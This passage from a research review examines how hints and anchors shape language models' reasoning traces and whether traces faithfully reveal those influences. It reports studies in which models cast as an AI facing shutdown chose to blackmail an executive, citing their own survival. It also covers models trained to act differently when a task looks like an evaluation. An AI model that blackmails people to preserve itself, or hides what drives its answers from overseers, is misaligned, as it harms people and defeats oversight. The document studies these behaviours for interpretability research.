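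The researchers then showed three models their own answers, asked whether each answer reflected the person's background or the model's own preference, and invited the model to revise it. Qwen3-32B mostly took back its kindest answers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini also moved closer to the human baseline, but their answers remained kinder than people's on average.

Li and colleagues conclude that models can recognize this bias when prompted but only partly fix it. The evidence for recognition is indirect, because it comes from which answers the models changed and not from what the models wrote about those answers. The question also suggested that something might be wrong. Even arbitrary revisions would make the kindest answers on a scale less kind, because those answers can't move in the other direction.

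Turning on reasoning also reduced the bias in three models without removing it. This differs from Kraishan's finding that more reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, perhaps because role-playing a survey respondent is a different task from choosing between options in a business scenario.

Li and colleagues did produce overcorrection by adjusting the answer probabilities directly. They divided the probability of each answer from a model playing a particular person by a power of its probability from the same model with no personal details:

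adjusted probability ∝ P(answer with personal details) ÷ P(answer without them)^α.

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the kind one 80% of the time when playing a particular person and 70% of the time with no personal details. With α at 0.5, the correction lowers the probability of the kind answer to 72%, and with α at 1, it lowers it to 63%. If 72% of similar people give the kind answer, the full correction overshoots by 9 points. In the experiment with Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought all six categories of the bias close to the human baseline, while an α of 1 pushed several below it.

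## How can a cue shape the answer after the model has named it?

After a model writes "the professor says B, but I should check", the professor's opinion is still in the prompt. A language model computes each token from the prompt and everything it has written so far, so the cue can still affect which fact the model recalls next, whether it checks a step, and which answer it gives.

The cue can influence the answer indirectly, by shaping later sentences that then shape the answer, or directly, when the model draws on the cue as it writes the answer. The direct route is more likely in the earlier example, where the model worked out 15, called the user's 7 incorrect and then answered 7.

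### How a hint nudges the reasoning

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) studied how a cue can affect the answer through the reasoning trace. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model much less capable than those of late 2026. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favored a wrong option. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint made the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they hand-picked a trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

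They then moved growing portions of each trace onto a prompt without the hint:

1. They cut the trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on to the end.
2. They placed each portion after the same question, with the hint removed.
3. The model continued from there 100 times, and they recorded how often it gave the hinted answer.

The new prompt contains no hint, so only the transplanted text can carry the hint's influence. The hinted answer became more likely as the researchers transplanted more sentences. The increase was usually gradual, and the model didn't immediately notice a flaw and turn back. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning and think the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often begins a reconsideration, appeared 30% less often in traces from hinted prompts.

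The researchers selected traces that ended in the hinted answer, which weakens the gradual increase as evidence that the hint changed the reasoning. A trace that reached B without a hint would also contain an argument for B, so transplanting more of it would also make B more likely. Repeating the procedure with such traces would show how much of the increase comes from the hint. The result for "Wait" is better evidence of the hint's effect because it comes from comparing hinted traces with unhinted ones.

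None of the 40 traces mentioned the hint, so applying the result to acknowledged cues is an inference. This is reasonable because an acknowledged hint also stays in the prompt and could bias the same small choices. But acknowledging the hint might make the model reconsider more often, an effect that could not appear in these traces.

In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose resumes differed only in a name that suggested a Black woman or a White man. On average, the kinds of sentences that appeared in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, although the result was statistically significant for only five of eight resumes. For example, sentences that described a candidate as overqualified made a rejection more likely. The estimate is partly correlational, but it shows how a name could affect a decision through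 ordinary-looking sentences that are only about experience.

### Removing an acknowledgment by resampling

Transplanting works poorly for traces that acknowledge the hint, because a sentence such as "the professor says B" would carry the hint into the new prompt. To test what the acknowledgment does, researchers could leave the hint in place and vary the acknowledgment:

1. Run the hinted prompt and stop the trace just before the model acknowledges the hint.
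2. Generate many continuations from that point, and sort them by whether the next sentence acknowledges the hint.
3. Let every continuation finish, and compare how often the two groups follow the hint.

All the continuations have the same question, hint and earlier reasoning, so question difficulty can't explain a difference between the groups. If the model followed the hint in 30% of the continuations that acknowledged it and 45% of the others, acknowledging the hint at that point would make the model 15 percentage points less likely to follow it.

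However, the model may acknowledge the hint a few sentences later instead. Macar and colleagues handled a similar problem by resampling each time a removed idea came back. They studied traces this way in which four reasoning models, playing an AI agent about to be shut down, decided to blackmail an executive. Some traces contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A reason that a model states in its trace may therefore have little effect on its decision.

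Models often disregard text pasted into their reasoning traces if they wouldn't have written it themselves. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes the same problem with helpful guidance inserted into a trace. The model would either stop reasoning at once or begin a new paragraph with a word like "Wait" and return to its own approach. Pasting in "I should ignore the professor" could therefore make acknowledgments seem less effective than they are.

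No known study has run the resampling test on acknowledged hints, but researchers have run a similar test on models' remarks that a prompt looks like an evaluation. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code handles) more often when a task looked like an evaluation. After resampling removed every such remark they could detect, the gap in type-hint use between tasks that looked like evaluations and tasks that didn't was still 7.0% in their main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. Because the researchers trained the models to behave this way, the behavior may depend less on the reasoning trace than a model's ordinary response to a cue does.

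In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues studied remarks that models made without such training. They identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units inside a model) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the trace. When they held these neurons at the level usual in the other sentences, the share of responses with such remarks fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and test set, to 1.4% or less.

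In QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, the intervention also reduced refusals of harmful requests. Losing the remarks explained only 4 to 10% of that decrease, while about half came from the same neurons' direct contribution to refusing. A remark and a change in behavior can thus share an internal cause, even if the remark itself has little effect. Recognizing a hint might similarly lead a model both to mention it and to treat it with caution.

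### Where an anchor acts inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the numbers it computes at each layer are called activations. Activation patching copies some activations from one run of the model into another to test which ones matter.

Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024 with 32 layers. They chose ten questions on which anchoring had affected the model and ran each one in three ways. In the clean run, the model read the prompt normally. In the corrupted run, they added noise to important words, including the anchor and the subject of the question. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back the clean activation for one word at one layer. If this brings the model's prediction back towards that of the clean run, the restored activation carries information that the prediction depends on. Their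 measure of recovery was

D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A large value means that restoring the activation undid much of the damage.

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and generally less than the subject of the question. The model's own earlier answer of "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, and compare it with selective accessibility in people.

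"Shallow" here refers to the model's early layers, not to the early part of a trace. The model uses all its layers for every token it writes, so an anchor that acts in early layers could still influence the last sentence. The anchor's activations may also stop mattering in later layers because the model has already moved the information to other words. The noise covered both the subject and the anchor, so the test shows which words the prediction depended on but doesn't isolate the anchor's effect.

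Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, isolated that pull by comparing prompts that differed only in the anchor. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options, and began each prompt with a sentence about a slot machine stopping on a number. In the control prompt, a string of X's replaced the number. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in a base version and a version further trained to follow instructions. The anchors shifted all four models' answers in the expected direction. A high anchor moved the instruction-tuned Qwen model's average answer by about 20% of the range of options, compared with 2% for the instruction-tuned Llama model.

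For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct option to the one matching the anchor. They then ranked parts of the model by how much each contributed to the anchor's effect on this preference, using a faster approximation of activation patching. Connections between components accounted for the effect better than individual components did. With one method, connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 and components 0.60 to 0.71, on a scale where a higher score means fewer parts are needed to account for the effect.

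These connections were concentrated in the earlier layers of the Llama models, which fits Huang and colleagues' result, but in the middle and later layers of the Qwen models. Early layers therefore do not explain anchoring in every model.

Within each model, about two-thirds of the most important connections were the same for high and low anchors. Training a model to follow instructions changed which connections mattered. In the base version of Qwen, protecting the top 5% of connections from a low anchor preserved 92% of the preference that the anchor would otherwise have removed. Protecting the connections that mattered most in the instruction-tuned version preserved only 29%. A method that reduces anchoring by altering particular connections might therefore need to change after further training.

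The models in Owusu and colleagues' experiment answered with a single letter, and Huang and colleagues patched short conversations that had no reasoning trace, so neither study can show whether naming an anchor weakens these connections.

Mirtaheri and Belkin tracked a hint through the reasoning by training probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify which option the hint had named. At the end of traces that never mentioned the hint, the probes were right more than 86% of the time for their Qwen and Gemma models. In one example, probe accuracy fell in the middle of the trace and rose again near the answer. They interpret this as the model returning to the hinted option.

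If they are right, a cue can regain influence after a long stretch of reasoning that doesn't mention it. But a probe shows only that information is present, and the activations just before an answer may reflect the answer that is coming. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) similarly distinguishes signals of a model's final answer from signals of what it is about to write.

### How much of the influence passes through the trace?

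In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In their main experiments, three small models did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases where it had changed their answer. The researchers suggest that many of these traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything that influenced an answer.

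They tried two other measures on traces that left out the hint. In the first, they replaced the whole trace with an ellipsis and counted the trace as faithful if the answer changed. More than 20% of the traces were faithful in many of the experiments, and up to 72% in one with a larger model. In the second, they trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that could be tested contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

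These two measures test whether the reasoning contributed to the answer, not whether it reveals the hint to a reader. A trace that makes a biased case for B would pass both tests while giving no sign that a professor had suggested B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled repeated traces and checked whether at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, the chance of at least one mention approached 90% for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For two subtler hints, it barely increased with more attempts. They take the increase as evidence that single traces are incomplete. But the chance rises with more attempts for any model that occasionally mentions the hint. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89).

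Their mediation test provides better evidence about how a hint acts. It separates the two routes by combining prompts and traces from different runs. These probabilities are invented:

| Prompt | Trace | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| No hint | Written with the hint | 40% |

Adding the hint while keeping the original trace raises the probability by 15 percentage points (the direct effect). Using the trace from the hinted run without the hint in the prompt raises it by 30 points (the indirect effect).

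With the professor hint, all three small models showed an indirect effect, even though their traces didn't mention the professor. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect, but their relative size depended on the model and the questions. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect when metadata in the prompt gave the answer, and smaller when black squares marked the suggested option. For the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the trace made the hinted answer less likely. The direct effect could still have made that answer more likely.

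If a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the trace, a trace that does mention the hint may not show how it influenced the answer. A model could reject the professor's opinion and then still recall more facts in favor of B. A mention can also overstate a hint's influence, as when Gemini's traces attributed answers to a professor's opinion even though the model had given the same answers without the hint.

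Bürger and colleagues had Qwen3-8B diagnose thyroid conditions from 22 facts about each patient. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses they examined, and a note about a possible thyroxine problem influenced at least 24%. Most of this influence passed through the trace. The model often began its trace by restating everything it had been told about the patient, but it almost never gave either fact as a reason.

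To measure the direct effect, the researchers took traces written without one of these facts and found the point at which the model had settled on an answer. They then added the fact to the prompt and recomputed only the answer. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine note, so most of the influence depended on the reasoning before the answer. These facts are legitimate medical evidence, so the model had no reason to resist them. Still, the result shows that when a model restates a fact, the restatement doesn't reveal how the model uses it.

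### Three accounts of an acknowledgment

An acknowledgment could trigger a check of the answer, report a decision that the model has already made, or be a habit of style. These accounts make different predictions:

| Account | How acknowledgment relates to the answer | What happens if researchers resample the acknowledgment away |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers a check | The model follows the cue less often after acknowledging it | The model follows the cue more often |
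| Reports a decision | The wording of the acknowledgment matches the answer | Little changes |
| Habit of style | There is little relation on questions of equal difficulty | Little changes |

The last two accounts differ on when the model decides. If the acknowledgment reports a decision, researchers should be able to predict the answer from the model's activations just before the acknowledgment. If the acknowledgment is a habit, the model could produce it before or after deciding. None of the accounts predicts that removing an acknowledgment would make the model follow the cue less often. That result would suggest that naming the cue strengthens its influence, as Mehta proposed.

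There is good evidence that checking can help. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that when models checked and corrected individual steps, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Bürger and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave a hinted answer much less often when they reasoned first than when they answered immediately. But neither result shows that acknowledging the hint led to the check. Words that seem to introduce a check can also fail to produce a useful one. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes models getting stuck in loops of unnecessary verification. When Kraishan had models restate the numbers in a prompt, anchoring fell only slightly.

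Some models make decisions before they write any reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict from a model's activations whether it would use an external tool, sometimes before it had written any tokens. Changing those activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new decision in its reasoning trace.

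This may not be true of other decisions, though. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a model's decision whether to act or abstain formed late in its reasoning. The Qwen3 models followed hints less often after reasoning, which also suggests that their first inclination wasn't final. In these cases, an acknowledgment could still report a decision, but one the model reached while reasoning.

The habit account fits models that mention a cue in nearly every trace, as gpt-oss-120b did with the suggested answers in Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical experiment. *AhaPro* (2026) cites research suggesting that steps that look reflective are sometimes decorative. But habit can't easily explain why gpt-oss-120b followed the suggested answer much more often when its trace mentioned the suggestion, unless those questions were harder.

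When a model only mentions a cue, the evidence favors habit as the explanation, because some models mention cues almost every time and making models restate them has little effect. Statements that reject the cue or admit its influence look more like reports of a decision, since they usually match the answer. The idea that acknowledging a cue triggers a useful check has the least direct support. The resampling test could still change this assessment, especially if researchers ran it separately for each grade of acknowledgment.
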